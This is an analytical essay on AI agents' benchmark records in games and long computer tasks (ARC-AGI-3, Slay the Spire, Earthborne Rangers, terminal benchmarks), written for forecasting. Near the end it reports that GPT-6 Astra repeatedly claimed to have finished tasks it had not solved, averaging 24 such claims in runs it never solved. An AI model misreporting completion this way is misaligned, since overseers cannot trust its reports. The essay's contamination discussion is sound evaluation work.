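Karten and colleagues designed the PokéAgent Challenge, a competition at the NeurIPS 2025 machine-learning conference, to make runs comparable. It had more than 100 teams and two tracks. In the speedrunning track, agents play *Pokémon Emerald* until they defeat the first gym leader, Roxanne. The organisers split this part of the game into 15 milestones and rank agents by how many they reach, then by time, then by number of actions. They count one action each time the agent outputs button presses.

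They also fixed what the environment tells the agent. The agent receives images of the game and some facts about its team, such as levels and health, but has to work out puzzles, obstacles, items and available moves itself. The software around the model, or harness, still differs between systems, so they describe each system by how it represents the game, which tools it has, how its memory works, what feedback it gets and whether the model has had further training.

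The organisers then ran five leading models in their own harness, which includes a tool for finding paths and separate helper agents for battles, gym puzzles and checking objectives. Gemini 3 Flash was fastest, averaging about 2 hours 24 minutes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also completed every milestone, but its runs took between 6 hours 25 minutes and 20 hours 45 minutes. The average human player took 1 hour 22 minutes, and the best speedrunner took 18 minutes.

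In these runs, Claude's success rate at reaching the first gym would be 100 percent with a 24-hour limit and zero with a six-hour limit. A forecast question that leaves out the time limit is therefore ambiguous, because either rate could apply.

No leading model made more than trivial progress in the competition without a sophisticated harness. General-purpose coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex CLI did better than bare models but had trouble staying coherent over thousands of decisions.

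The main limitation of the speedrunning track is that it covers only a small part of the game. It ends at the first gym, which takes thousands of steps to reach, and the organisers chose that endpoint to keep costs down. An agent that gets there reliably may still get lost later, when there are more places to go and more things to remember. The track gives cleaner comparisons than the livestreamed playthroughs, but on a much shorter task.

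The other track consists of battles against opponents, each lasting about 20 to 100 turns. Specialised systems that use reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) or search dominated it, and language models lagged. The organisers had to offer a longer timer because the usual 60 to 90 seconds a turn was too short for language models. One of the published ratings is the expected chance of beating a randomly chosen opponent. A score above 50 percent means only that an agent is better than the typical competitor, so an agent can move above or below 50 percent when the other competitors change.

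### Why the two records differ

Poor play in Pokémon mostly slows an agent down, whereas in NetHack it leads to death, which ends the game. Suppose an agent wins each gym battle in Pokémon on 80 percent of its attempts. It will eventually beat all eight gym leaders, after ten attempts on average. If a single defeat ended the game, it would beat all eight only 17 percent of the time.

Documentation also helps much more in Pokémon than in NetHack. The towns, caves and gym leaders are in the same places in every copy of a given Pokémon title, so an agent that remembers a walkthrough knows where to go next. NetHack has an extensive wiki and public source code, but neither shows where the stairs are in a newly generated dungeon. The agent has to apply general advice to new situations thousands of times, and in the 2024 tests models failed to do this even when they knew the advice.

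The repeated-dungeon experiment partly tests this explanation by making NetHack more like Pokémon. The map stays the same, and an agent that dies returns to the start with its log intact. Scores in several series rose from below 5 percent to between 20 and 40 percent. Having five tries would bring some improvement by itself, but most series by GPT-5.6 agents that had five tries and no log stayed near the bottom. Being able to look up what happened last time seems to account for most of the improvement.

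Antithesis used software that explores many possible continuations of a game. Ryan and colleagues say that it finds a path to victory within five minutes on nearly 80 percent of dungeons. This isn't a success rate for a language-model agent, because the software searches for a winning sequence of moves and can abandon those that fail. To exclude this result, a forecasting question about AI winning most games of NetHack should require the agent to play each new dungeon once, from start to finish, without returning to an earlier point after a death.

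## The record on unfamiliar puzzle games: ARC-AGI-3

A language model that plays NetHack or Pokémon has almost certainly been trained on advice about the game. The ARC Prize Foundation built ARC-AGI-3 to remove that advantage. Its 135 small games are new, and the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The best model scored 0.5 percent in March 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in September.

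### How the games work

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo its last move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. At launch, ARC Prize told the models only that they were playing a game, that the goal was to win, and how the program would read their replies.

Designers at ARC Prize's studio made each game by hand. According to the technical report, *ARC-AGI-3*, they left out letters, numbers and familiar symbols, so that a player needs only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. As a practical test of novelty, they considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50 percent shorter than two separate solutions combined.

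Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine what the player learned earlier. The designers aimed for levels that random play would solve no more than once in 10,000 tries, except for the first level, which serves as a tutorial. In the public game ls20, random play solves the first level once in 355 tries.

### What a player has to discover in cd82

ARC Prize labels its games with four-character codes because a descriptive name could give away the rules. In the public game cd82, the screen shows a container, some paint and, in the top-left corner, a target pattern that the player has to reproduce. One key rotates the container and another applies the paint. The container's orientation determines which side gets the colour, so the player has to turn it the right way before painting.

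The effect of each key is easy to notice, but it is harder to realise that the pattern in the corner is a target and that rotating the container is a way to match it. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 had identified what the rotation key did by its fourth step and had seen the paint key work by its sixth. It never connected the two keys to the target, and it scored zero.

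Eight of the 11 people who tried cd82 finished all six levels, and the other three got no further than level 2. ARC Prize concludes that the game is hard to understand at first but not especially hard after that. Models showed a similar split. In late July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) noted that no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past level 1 of cd82. GPT-5.6 Sol, however, finished all six in OpenAI's own harness. In a game like this, one insight can let a player finish several levels, so scores can jump suddenly.

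### How ARC Prize tested people

ARC Prize paid members of the public $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session in San Francisco, plus $5 for each game they solved. Participants had one attempt at each game but could restart the level they were on. Each attempt could last at most 30 minutes, and the median was 7.4 minutes. The technical report lists 486 participants and 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, but ARC Prize's article on the human data lists 458 participants.

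ARC Prize sent a game back to its designer if fewer than two people finished it. Its claim that people can solve 100 percent of the games is therefore true by construction, and is little evidence of how well a typical person does.

In the public data, only two of 12 people finished the six-level game sp80. If ARC Prize scored these players the way it scores models, with nothing for unfinished levels and more weight on later ones, they could average at most 35 percent, however efficiently they played. For cd82, the limit would be 77 percent. The blogger Alberto writes in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that people reliably score above 90 percent, which is hard to reconcile with these limits.

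### The scores from March to September 2026

All the scores in this table come from ARC Prize's own tests on the 55 semi-private games.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Harness | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Claude Opus 4.6 (max effort) | 0.50 percent | official, original prompt | about $8,900 |
| spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43 percent | official, original prompt | — |
| about 1 June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5 percent | official, new prompt | over $10,000 |
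| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol (max effort) | 7.8 percent | official, new prompt | close to $20,000 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 (high effort) | 30.16 percent | official, new prompt | — |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra (max effort) | 62.7 percent | Standard | $26,098 |

The first two scores are too low to rank the models. On 55 games, 0.50 percent equals about a quarter of one game. The launch models also changed order when ARC Prize recalculated their scores in April. Opus 4.6 rose from 0.25 to 0.50 percent and overtook Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which went from 0.37 to 0.40. GPT-5.4 fell from 0.26 to 0.20, even though the new scoring rule was more lenient. GPT-5.5's score is below the recalculated score for Opus 4.6, although Alberto calls GPT-5.5's result a record for its time.

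The prompt changed with Opus 4.8, so its score is not directly comparable with those of the six earlier models. The harness had always carried the model's whole reply over to the next turn, so a model could leave notes for itself. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* explains that ARC Prize rewrote the prompt to invite such notes explicitly. ARC Prize did not retest the earlier models because it estimated that this would cost $40,000. The rise from 0.5 to 1.5 percent may therefore come from the better model, the better prompt or both. Both scores are close to zero, so this makes little difference to the overall rise, but it matters to anyone who fits a curve through the early points.

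In September, ARC Prize began calling its provider-neutral set-up the Standard harness. It handles notes much as the June set-up did, so Astra's score of 62.7 percent with it appears to continue the series. Astra's 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter belongs in a separate series.

ARC Prize also didn't test every model equally thoroughly. It ran Opus 5 only at high effort because the testing window was short, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), so 30.16 percent may not have been the model's best. ARC Prize's testing policy limits each run to $10,000, which the Sol and Astra runs far exceeded. A larger budget doesn't explain Astra's best score, though, because its run at medium effort cost $48,090, nearly twice as much as the run at maximum effort, and scored 24 points lower. ARC Prize attributes the difference in cost to the number of moves, since a model that reasons harder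 takes fewer of them and so needs fewer calls to the developer's servers.

In this series, the crossing date for a score of 50 percent on the Standard harness is 3 September 2026. The best verified score 41 days earlier was 30.16 percent, so a forecaster who waited for a score in the forties before predicting a crossing would have missed it.

The crossing is also based on a single run, since ARC Prize doesn't average over several. Scores between 0 and 100 with a mean of 62.7 have a standard deviation of at most 48 points. If the 55 games are a random sample of games of this kind, the standard error is at most 6.5 points and the 95 percent interval is no wider than about 50 to 75. Astra's average on such games is therefore probably above 50, though perhaps not by much.

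Two reported scores are hard to place in the table. ARC Prize put Anthropic's Fable-class models at around 20 percent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. That is well above Sol's 7.8 percent, yet The Decoder still treats Sol as the record holder before Opus 5. The survey by Luo and colleagues lists about 80 for Claude Fable 5.2. That score would be a record on the Standard harness but is lower than Astra's Provider Adapter scores, so its significance depends on which harness produced it.

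### Why public-set scores don't belong in the series

Agno, a company that makes software for building agents, ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the 25 public games in its own harness. Agno's *ARC-AGI-Arcade* lists 96 percent for a run without notes from earlier runs, and 100 percent for two runs that reused such notes. The same model scored 7.8 percent in ARC Prize's test on the semi-private games. The harness, the games and the notes all differed, so the gap can't be attributed to any one of them.

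ARC Prize's statements about the two sets also conflict. In its technical report, it describes the public games as deliberately easier, but in its testing policy, it describes them as harder than the semi-private games and expects models to score higher on the semi-private set. Until ARC Prize resolves this, a forecaster can't safely use a public score to predict a semi-private one, even with the same harness.

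### How Astra's action counts compare with people's

The models also began to finish games and to waste fewer moves. GPT-5.6 Sol was the first model to finish a whole game in ARC Prize's tests. Two weeks later, Opus 5 finished five more of the public games, four of them at or above human level, according to The Decoder. In September, ARC Prize reported that Astra had used fewer actions than the median person tested on 96 percent of levels.

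The 96 percent figure must come from the Provider Adapter runs or cover only the levels that Astra finished. It can't apply to every level of the run that scored 62.7 percent, because an agent earns at least full marks on any level it finishes in fewer actions than the median person. An agent that did this on 96 percent of levels would score roughly 90 or more overall, even if it failed all the others.

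The comparison favours people because ARC Prize's baseline for a level excludes those who didn't complete it, but it also favours the models because they can think for as long as they like without using an action. ARC Prize counts actions because this penalises blind trial and error and allows a direct comparison with people. Comparing costs gives a very different result. Astra's best Standard run cost about $475 a game, while a person who tried nine games in a session cost ARC Prize about $20 a game.

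### What the score shows, and the sceptics' answer

ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. It uses its benchmarks to measure the remaining gap between AI and people. A score of 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3 would mean an agent had matched the median human baseline on every level of every game. ARC Prize expects to need new versions as models close each gap, and its policy is to release one roughly every year.

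OpenAI defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, which these games don't test. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) points out that OpenAI published no result for Astra on GDPval, its test of professional tasks. Even a very high score by ARC Prize's measure would therefore not show whether Astra meets OpenAI's definition.

The forum user momom2, in *momom2's shortform*, calls the contrast between "100% human-solvable" and under 1 percent for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize chose its measures to get a striking result. The complaint about the contrast is fair, because the human figure counts games that at least two people finished, while the AI figure is an average score across all the games, with deductions for wasted moves.

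momom2 also argues that the score is close to a yes-or-no measure of whether an agent matches the best human. This goes too far, particularly since ARC Prize moved to a median baseline, because an agent that takes twice the human number of actions still earns 25 percent for a level. But the score does rise steeply near human efficiency. An agent that cuts its actions from four times the human number to 1.2 times raises its score for a level from 6 to 69 percent. Some of the jump between July and September may therefore come from agents finishing levels more efficiently, rather than finishing levels that had defeated earlier models.

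A more serious doubt is whether the games are still unfamiliar to the models. ARC Prize keeps the semi-private games secret and forbids developers from keeping them, but developers can train their models on similar puzzles. ARC Prize believes this happened with the two earlier versions of the benchmark, whether by accident or on purpose. While solving an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's mapping of numbers to colours, which the prompt hadn't mentioned.

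Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so it could have trained the model for that format. Guanghan Ning tested the model on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games. Opus 5 scored 43.4, level with Kimi K3 and Fable 5, and its lead over Opus 4.8 was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one conventional puzzle before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in an unusual way. Ning considers this pattern consistent with training on similar games, though the test can't show what data Anthropic used.

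Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, replied that one weak result on an unusual game could be an isolated regression. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games while trailing far behind overall. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had made broader gains on Witness, though much smaller ones. Both therefore accept that the model improved at unfamiliar games in general, but it is unclear how much of the jump on ARC-AGI-3 was specific to that kind of puzzle. Witness is a single private test, but its result is a reason to expect slower progress on a game that developers haven't been trying to beat.

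## The record on strategy card games: Slay the Spire and Earthborne Rangers

Slay the Spire is one of the best-documented card games of the past decade, while Earthborne Rangers is obscure. By autumn 2026, GPT-6 Astra was succeeding more often than not in both, though with large qualifications. It won almost every run of Slay the Spire at the lowest difficulty but only about one in six at the highest. Its perfect scores in Earthborne Rangers depended on a card that the testers then banned.

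### How a run of Slay the Spire works

In Slay the Spire, the player climbs a tower, choosing a route through a branching map of fights, shops and other events. In a fight, the player usually draws five cards a turn, has three energy to play them, and can see what each enemy is about to do. Winning a fight earns new cards for the deck. The player also collects potions and relics, which are items with lasting effects. A run has three acts, each ending in a boss fight. If the character dies, the player starts again from the bottom, with a new map and new rewards.

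*Claude Plays Slay the Spire 2*, by the blogger ndwang, describes each battle as a puzzle. Even the first battle can be hard. GamesRadar+'s *For an unhinged 84 minutes, Slay the Spire 2 expert contemplates* covers a video in which the player Jorbs works out how to open a simple fight. Four Strike cards over two turns deal 24 damage. A Bash card followed by two Strikes deals 26, but only 17 if the player can play just one Strike on the second turn. Even with a simulator, Jorbs took about 75 minutes to approach an answer. GamesRadar+ guesses that a player could finish two whole runs at the sequel's top difficulty in the length of the video, so people must make most choices by judgement.

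The choices between fights are harder to assess because their effects appear much later. Junpei Komiyama, who helped build an AI system for the sequel, explains the problem in an interview with the Japanese games site AUTOMATON, *『Slay the Spire 2』のアセンション10に“80％勝てるAI”は「石の加湿器」が大好きで、絶対に捨てゲーしない鬼メンタル*. A card taken in the first act may win the boss fight in the third, or it may weaken the deck enough to lose the run in the first. The player doesn't know which cards and relics will turn up later, so luck can outweigh the quality of the player's decisions, and a single result is weak evidence of how well the agent played.

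The game also has difficulty levels called Ascensions, each of which adds a handicap to all the earlier ones. The original has 20. The sequel, which went on sale in unfinished form on 5 March 2026, has 10, according to PC Gamer's *Is roguelike deckbuilder sequel Slay the Spire 2 worth playing*. As the level rises, the player earns less gold and enemies hit harder, and at the sequel's level 10 the third act ends with two bosses in a row.

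### Win rates on SpireClimb

*AI systems are improving rapidly at Slay the Spire and its sequel* (Ou and Chen, 2026) introduced SpireClimb, Epoch AI's benchmark for the game, on 14 October. The agent has to click the right things on the screen and play for long stretches without help. A misplaced click can therefore make it lose a run it would have won through a text interface. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) suggest that a model that does well on SpireClimb may also be better at office work on a computer.

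The figures below come from Mantell and Stewart, except those for the sequel's lowest difficulty, which The Decoder reported in the summer.

| Game | Difficulty | Player | Runs won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slay the Spire | lowest | best models of about April 2026 | struggled to win at all |
| Slay the Spire | lowest | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 98 percent |
| Slay the Spire | highest | GPT-6.1 Sol (tested by October 2026) | 20 percent |
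| Slay the Spire | highest | GPT-6 Astra | 17 percent |
| Slay the Spire | highest | other models tested | almost none |
| Slay the Spire | highest | top human players | about 85 percent |
| Slay the Spire 2 | lowest | leading models in five set-ups of the AGI-Eval assessment | none |
| Slay the Spire 2 | lowest | human players in general | 16 percent |
| Slay the Spire 2 | highest | GPT-6 Astra | 35 percent |
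| Slay the Spire 2 | highest | top human players | about 95 percent |

Astra's 98 percent win rate at the original game's lowest difficulty is well above 50 percent. A win rate that rounds to 98 percent requires at least 40 runs, since 39 wins in 40 is 97.5 percent. Even with 40 runs, the 95 percent Wilson interval would be 87 to nearly 100 percent.

At the highest difficulty, win rates are just as clearly below half. Eight wins in 40 runs, or 20 percent, would give an interval of 10 to 35 percent. Astra's 35 percent on the sequel is closer to half, and with 40 runs the interval would be 22 to 50 percent. The order of the top two models on the original game means little, because a tester would need about 2,600 runs of each model to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing true win rates of 20 and 17 percent.

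The date when an agent first won more than half its runs at the lowest difficulty depends on whether we use the model's release or the result's publication. Astra came out on 3 September, but Epoch AI published its win rates on 14 October. Other models also won over 90 percent of their runs, so an agent that could win most of its runs may have existed before September. At the sequel's lowest difficulty, a published result had passed half by July, but it was only the AgenticSTS agent's six wins in ten games.

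Astra's win rate on the original game falls from 98 percent at the lowest difficulty to 17 percent at the highest. If Astra had the same chance of surviving each of the three acts, and the acts were independent, it would survive an act 99.3 percent of the time at the lowest difficulty and about 55 percent of the time at the highest. To win half its runs at the highest difficulty, it would have to survive an act 79 percent of the time. Real acts aren't independent, because the deck and any lost health carry over, but the example shows roughly how much better Astra would have to play.

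### How much the models already knew

Slay the Spire is nearly a decade old, so models have probably learned a lot about it from their training data. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI agents, cites the game's detailed wikis as one reason an agent could rebuild it from scratch. Claude Opus 4.6 produced a text version that was mostly playable but somewhat broken.

Ou and Chen used the sequel, which models know less about, to check whether scores on the original came from prior knowledge. Astra won 35 percent of runs at the sequel's highest difficulty, about twice its rate on the original. Epoch AI says that the sequel's highest difficulty is easier than the original's, so the higher rate doesn't show that Astra plays the sequel better. But the result suggests that the scores on the original don't come entirely from prior knowledge.

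Top human players' results offer a rough way to adjust for the easier setting. Their estimated win rate rises from 85 percent on the original to 95 percent on the sequel, which multiplies their odds of winning by about 3.4. Astra's odds rise by a factor of about 2.6. We would expect a small shortfall like this if Astra had lost some of the benefit of its prior knowledge, but the human figures are too rough to support much of a conclusion. If the top players' true win rate on the sequel were 93 percent, their odds would rise by a factor of only 2.3, which is less than Astra's gain.

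The sequel is also a weak test of how well an agent plays an unfamiliar game. In PC Gamer's *After beating Slay the Spire 2 with an 8 year old deck*, the reviewer won on a first attempt with a strategy from the original. Three of the five characters return with the same starting decks and relics, and many of their later cards are familiar too. An agent that has learned the original from wikis can reuse much of that knowledge. Renaming the cards, as Lowe and Keemink did, removes more of this advantage than switching to the sequel does.

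### What specialised engines show about the highest difficulty

Most runs at the highest difficulty appear to be winnable, so bad luck alone does not rule out majority success there. The human win rates support this, and a specialised engine gives stronger evidence. *Amber Eye*, published by 8e9f in December 2026, reports 100 games that the engine played at the original game's highest difficulty with a character called the Ironclad. The engine won 90, which gives an interval of 83 to 94 percent for its win rate. It had no access to the random numbers that determine future events.

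Amber Eye is a game engine, not a language model. It started with almost no knowledge of the game and learned by playing itself, like AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess and Go program. It played 13.8 million games in about a month of training on a desktop computer. At 40 minutes a game, a person would need about a thousand years to play that many. During a game, the engine considers up to 262,000 positions before each move.

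AUTOMATON's *『Slay the Spire 2』の超難関アセンション10を「80％クリアできるAI」が誕生* reports that a system called AlphaDefect wins about 80 percent of its Slay the Spire 2 runs at Ascension level 10. It uses a separate neural network for each of six characters and learned from rewards for climbing floors and beating bosses.

These results show that win rates well above 50 percent are possible, but not how soon a language-model agent will exceed 50 percent. As with NetHack, asking whether "an AI" can win is too loose, because one already can at the highest difficulty. Even a question restricted to language-model agents needs to specify whether the agent may use such an engine, since an agent that passed every decision to Amber Eye would win most of its games without playing well itself.

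### How Earthborne Rangers works

In Earthborne Rangers, the player explores a wilderness, dealing with creatures and obstacles while pursuing objectives. Epoch AI's test, EBR-bench, covers the first five in-game days of a campaign that lasts 20 to 25. The 21 objectives include completing missions and unlocking rewards, and the agent has to discover what they are. It receives the rulebook, a map and a tool for looking up cards. It can also keep notes, which are its only way to retain specific information after compaction.

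Before each playthrough, the player builds a deck of 24 cards, which serves as both health and a clock. Attacks and obstacles cause "fatigue", which removes cards from the top of the deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. In its July report, Epoch AI compared how well agents avoided running out of cards.

| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds per day |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | 3.5 | about 5.3 |
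| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | about 7.7 |
| Expert human | 0.6 | about 15 |

The figures fit a formula in which a day lasts 24 / (1 + fatigue) rounds, assuming the player uses up one card a round in addition to any lost to fatigue. The agents had closed almost half of the gap in fatigue between random and expert play, but only a quarter of the gap in rounds. Under this formula, the same reduction in fatigue adds more rounds when fatigue is already low. Reducing it from 3.5 to 2.5 adds about 1.5 rounds a day, while reducing it from 2.1 to 1.1 adds 3.7. A strategy that avoids most fatigue can therefore produce a sudden jump in the score.

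### No improvement with practice in July

Epoch AI had Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 play the game up to 30 times in a row. Their scores stayed roughly flat and far below the 20 objectives an experienced human player reached. Leading models started from modestly higher scores than those of a year earlier, but they still didn't improve with practice.

The agents made little use of the playthroughs set aside for learning. The game offers 32 types of deck, not counting smaller variations, and Epoch AI estimates that the strongest deck can score up to twice as much as the weakest. Yet each model used one type in at least half of its practice playthroughs, and some used only one type throughout. Claude Opus 4.8 tried far fewer types than the older Opus 4.1.

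Epoch AI also gave the agents a strategy guide containing all the advice an experienced player could think of. The guide added only 2 to 3.5 objectives and the agents still played badly, so their own poor note-taking wasn't the whole problem. A later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more, which suggests that part of the difficulty was turning general advice into moves.

Epoch AI acknowledged at the time that the finding had limits. It had tested each model in only one to three series of playthroughs, and a better harness might have produced higher scores, although informal trials with Claude Code and Codex showed no significant gain. Epoch AI also thought that training aimed at similar games could plausibly raise scores, and that developers had probably not prioritized it. The flat results for that summer's models gave little indication of how a new model would perform.

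### The outside audit

Epoch AI hired Generality Labs, which audits benchmarks, to review the test. In its review, dated 31 July, Generality Labs found no particular flaws in the game as a test of play and called it "extremely well constructed". It also found a bug in the game software, which Epoch AI fixed on 27 August.

The auditors were more critical of EBR-bench as a test of learning, arguing that its set-up made it hard for agents to show what they could learn. Agents let their notes fill up with irrelevant anecdotes and didn't correct contradictions, so the auditors suggested forcing agents to reorganise their notes regularly. They also suggested warning agents before compaction, timing compaction to fit breaks in the game, and using the same compaction method for every model.

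Epoch AI declined these changes because it wants to measure whether an agent can organise its own notes and cope with compaction. It lets each model use its developer's compaction method because customers would probably do the same. This is reasonable for predicting performance in ordinary use, but a low score can then reflect the set-up as well as the model, and forecasters should expect a better harness to change the result.

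The auditors also wanted agents to have substantially more playthroughs. Epoch AI tried 18 instead of ten but dropped the longer runs in September because they cost a lot and made little difference. To measure learning more directly, it compared scores after ten playthroughs with scores after two. At the time of the audit, scores were no higher after ten, but by October several leading models gained two or more objectives from the extra playthroughs.

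### The human baseline

From 15 July to 15 August, Epoch AI studied people playing under conditions close to the agents'. It recruited 15 participants through the benchmark creators' personal and professional networks and paid them $30 an hour for up to 60 hours. They used a text interface built on the same game software, had up to ten playthroughs, and knew that only the last two would count. Two dropped out, and Epoch AI excluded them from the results. The best participant completed all 21 objectives.

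Participants earned an extra 25 percent for reaching 10 objectives, which Epoch AI described as "better than AI", and 50 percent for reaching 15, which it described as expert performance. So the best agents at the time were probably completing fewer than 10 of the 21 objectives, or less than 48 percent.

Thirteen people from the creators' own networks aren't a representative sample of the public, or even of board-game players. If the two who left were struggling, excluding them raised the human average. The study is much better evidence of what people can do than one expert's recollection, but its average is a rough standard for judging agents.

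### Astra and the banned card

GPT-6 Astra then got a perfect score on over half its attempts, as Epoch AI reported on 7 October. It relied on one powerful card that lets a player avoid much of the fatigue management and route planning the test is meant to measure. Earlier models had also used the card, but none had used it to full effect.

The strength of this result depends on what counts as an attempt. If an attempt is a full series of ten playthroughs, the best-of-two rule applies, and Astra could have got a perfect score in more than half of its attempts with only a 30 percent chance of one in each scored playthrough. The sample was probably also small, since Epoch AI tests a model in five or ten series, so the true rate of perfect scores could be below half.

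Astra may also have had clearer instructions than the models tested in July. From 21 August, the prompt stated more explicitly that the agent was responsible for discovering the 21 objectives. The new prompt can't explain all of Astra's lead, because other models tested with it didn't exploit the card in the same way.

On 22 September, Epoch AI removed the card from the game and from all the reference material. It replaced the published scores of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 with results from the new version, and Astra's published score also comes from that version. The ban affected Astra, whose perfect scores had depended on the card, but it made no significant difference to several other leading models, so their older scores are probably still comparable.

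Epoch AI says that since Astra's release, leading models have on average outperformed the median person and have occasionally matched the best. It doesn't say whether any of those top performances came without the card, so the evidence that an agent can complete all 21 objectives more often than not applies only to the original version of the game.

The September update also added a harness in which a head agent can direct up to four others. Epoch AI wanted to see whether several agents would explore more strategies than one, since single agents kept repeating the same ones. The agents can play up to four games at once, and the head agent chooses whether to play or delegate. They can start the scored playthroughs only after all the practice games have finished. Epoch AI still tests models with the card allowed, but its leaderboard includes only single-agent scores with the card banned.

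### Whether the perfect scores count

The case for counting Astra's perfect scores is strong. The card was part of the game, and Epoch AI calls its use "a legitimate approach". The best human participant used the same card. Earlier models had access to it but failed to exploit it, so doing so took some skill. Good Slay the Spire players spend much of their effort finding card combinations that nearly break the game, and wins that use them still count.

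The case against starts from what Epoch AI wanted to measure, which was whether an agent can learn a complex task, including when to rest, how to travel and which threats to deal with first. A perfect score achieved by avoiding most of those decisions is weak evidence that the agent could handle them, or that it would do well at the next unfamiliar game, which may have no such card.

The pass condition should determine how a forecast is resolved. Astra's result counts if the question was whether an agent would complete all 21 objectives in most attempts under the rules in force at the time. The version without the card is a new task and needs its own crossing date. Forecasters should give the result less weight as evidence of general skill at long games.

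The ban also makes the comparison with people less fair. The study of human players ended more than a month before the ban, and its best participant relied on the card, but Epoch AI still shows that person's score on a chart of agents that can't use it. The chart therefore overstates how far agents trail the best human player. A fair comparison would require people to play again without the card.

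## Long tasks on which most runs still fail

GPT-6 Astra fails most of its runs on the hardest Slay the Spire setting and on at least one other long test. Many other low scores still cited come from older models, so they are weak evidence about what agents could do by late 2026.

### Tests that include autumn 2026 models

The test closest to the 50 percent line consists of long computer tasks. The first version, *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, July 2026), includes 46 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands, such as repairing a broken climate-data program or reproducing an experiment from a published paper. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, October 2026) repaired faulty tasks, doubled the time limit to three hours and added 31 tasks. Thirty of these are reconstruction tasks, in which the agent sees example output from a scientific or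 engineering program and has to write a program that behaves the same way on new cases.

Three other tests have recent results. Agents' Last Exam, which the data company Snorkel AI lists on its leaderboards, consists of long professional assignments. *Embodied Playground* (2026) covers robotics, and *LOLPlay* (2026) has 36 tasks in the real-time battle game League of Legends.

| Test | What counts as a pass | Best agent | Success rate | Date | Source |
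|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0 | at least 95 percent of a task's credit | GPT-6 Astra | 48.1 percent | October 2026 | Li and colleagues |
| Agents' Last Exam | a correct, checkable outcome | Claude Opus 5.5 | 38.2 percent | autumn 2026 | Snorkel AI |
| Robotics tasks (set of 100) | success on the first attempt | Claude Opus 5.5 | 29.2 percent | October 2026 | *Embodied Playground* |
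| League of Legends tasks | the full task | GPT-6 Astra | 25.0 percent | November 2026 | *LOLPlay* |

Even with a second attempt, Opus 5.5's robotics score rises only to 35.9 percent, still below half. The League of Legends result may reflect speed more than length, since Astra used about 38 turns per task and took more than eight seconds per turn.

On other new tests, agents succeeded more than half the time from the start. On *Mine Odyssey* (2026), a navigation test published in October, Astra completed 85.6 percent of tasks, Opus 5.5 completed 73.9 percent, and Opus 5 completed 50.6 percent, using about 240 decisions per task. *BizAgentBench* (2026), a test of business tasks from the same month, requires an agent to reach the goal, follow the prescribed process and leave protected things alone. Opus 5 did all three in 64 percent of its runs. Difficulty for current agents therefore depends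 on more than length, although success tends to fall as tasks get longer.

### Why the terminal benchmark's two scores don't make a trend

The best score on the terminal benchmark rose from 28.3 percent in July, when Grok 4.5 solved 13 of 46 tasks, to 48.1 percent in October, when Astra solved 37 of 77. The rise comes from the new tasks, so it would be misleading to extend the trend, which would put the best score above 50 percent within weeks. Astra solved 24 of the 30 reconstruction tasks (80 percent) but only 13 of the other 47 (28 percent). GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14 of those 47. All but one of the 47 date from July, so the best score on nearly the same tasks hardly changed, although agents had twice as long.

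Sol's score on these tasks doubled, from 7 of 46 in July to 14 of 47 in October, although the model was the same. The longer time limit can explain only part of this. In July no model averaged more than 0.51 of the available credit after 90 minutes, while in October Sol reached 0.53 after an hour. The repairs probably account for much of the difference, though the reasoning settings may have changed too. Grok 4.5's July score is harder to interpret because Li and colleagues didn't retest the model, and its successor, Grok 4.6, appears to have solved no more than 12 of the 77 tasks.

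In October, Astra was two tasks short of succeeding on most of the 77 tasks. If these are a random sample of such tasks, the 95 percent Wilson interval for its success rate is 37 to 59 percent, so the true rate could be above or below half. A different mix of tasks could also have put Astra above half. With 40 reconstruction tasks instead of 30, and the same success rate on each kind, it would have scored 52 percent.

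More time would probably not have helped Astra much, because nearly all the tasks it solved took it less than an hour. A different model might do better. Neither version of the benchmark includes results for any Claude model, and Opus 5.5 beat Astra on both Agents' Last Exam and the robotics tasks. The published record could therefore pass 50 percent as soon as somebody pays for another run, but that may take a while, since Li and colleagues put the cost of Astra's run at about $30,600 at list prices.

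The harness makes the test somewhat easier than unsupervised work, because it checks the result whenever an agent claims to have finished and lets the agent continue if the work is incomplete. Astra typically first claimed to have finished after seven minutes, and it made an average of 24 such claims in runs it never solved. Its success rate would probably be lower if the first claim ended the run.

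### How the pass bar moves the answer

Each terminal task consists of subtasks, and the grader gives each one a score r between 0 and 1 and a weight w. The reward for the task is the weighted average:

R = Σwr / Σw

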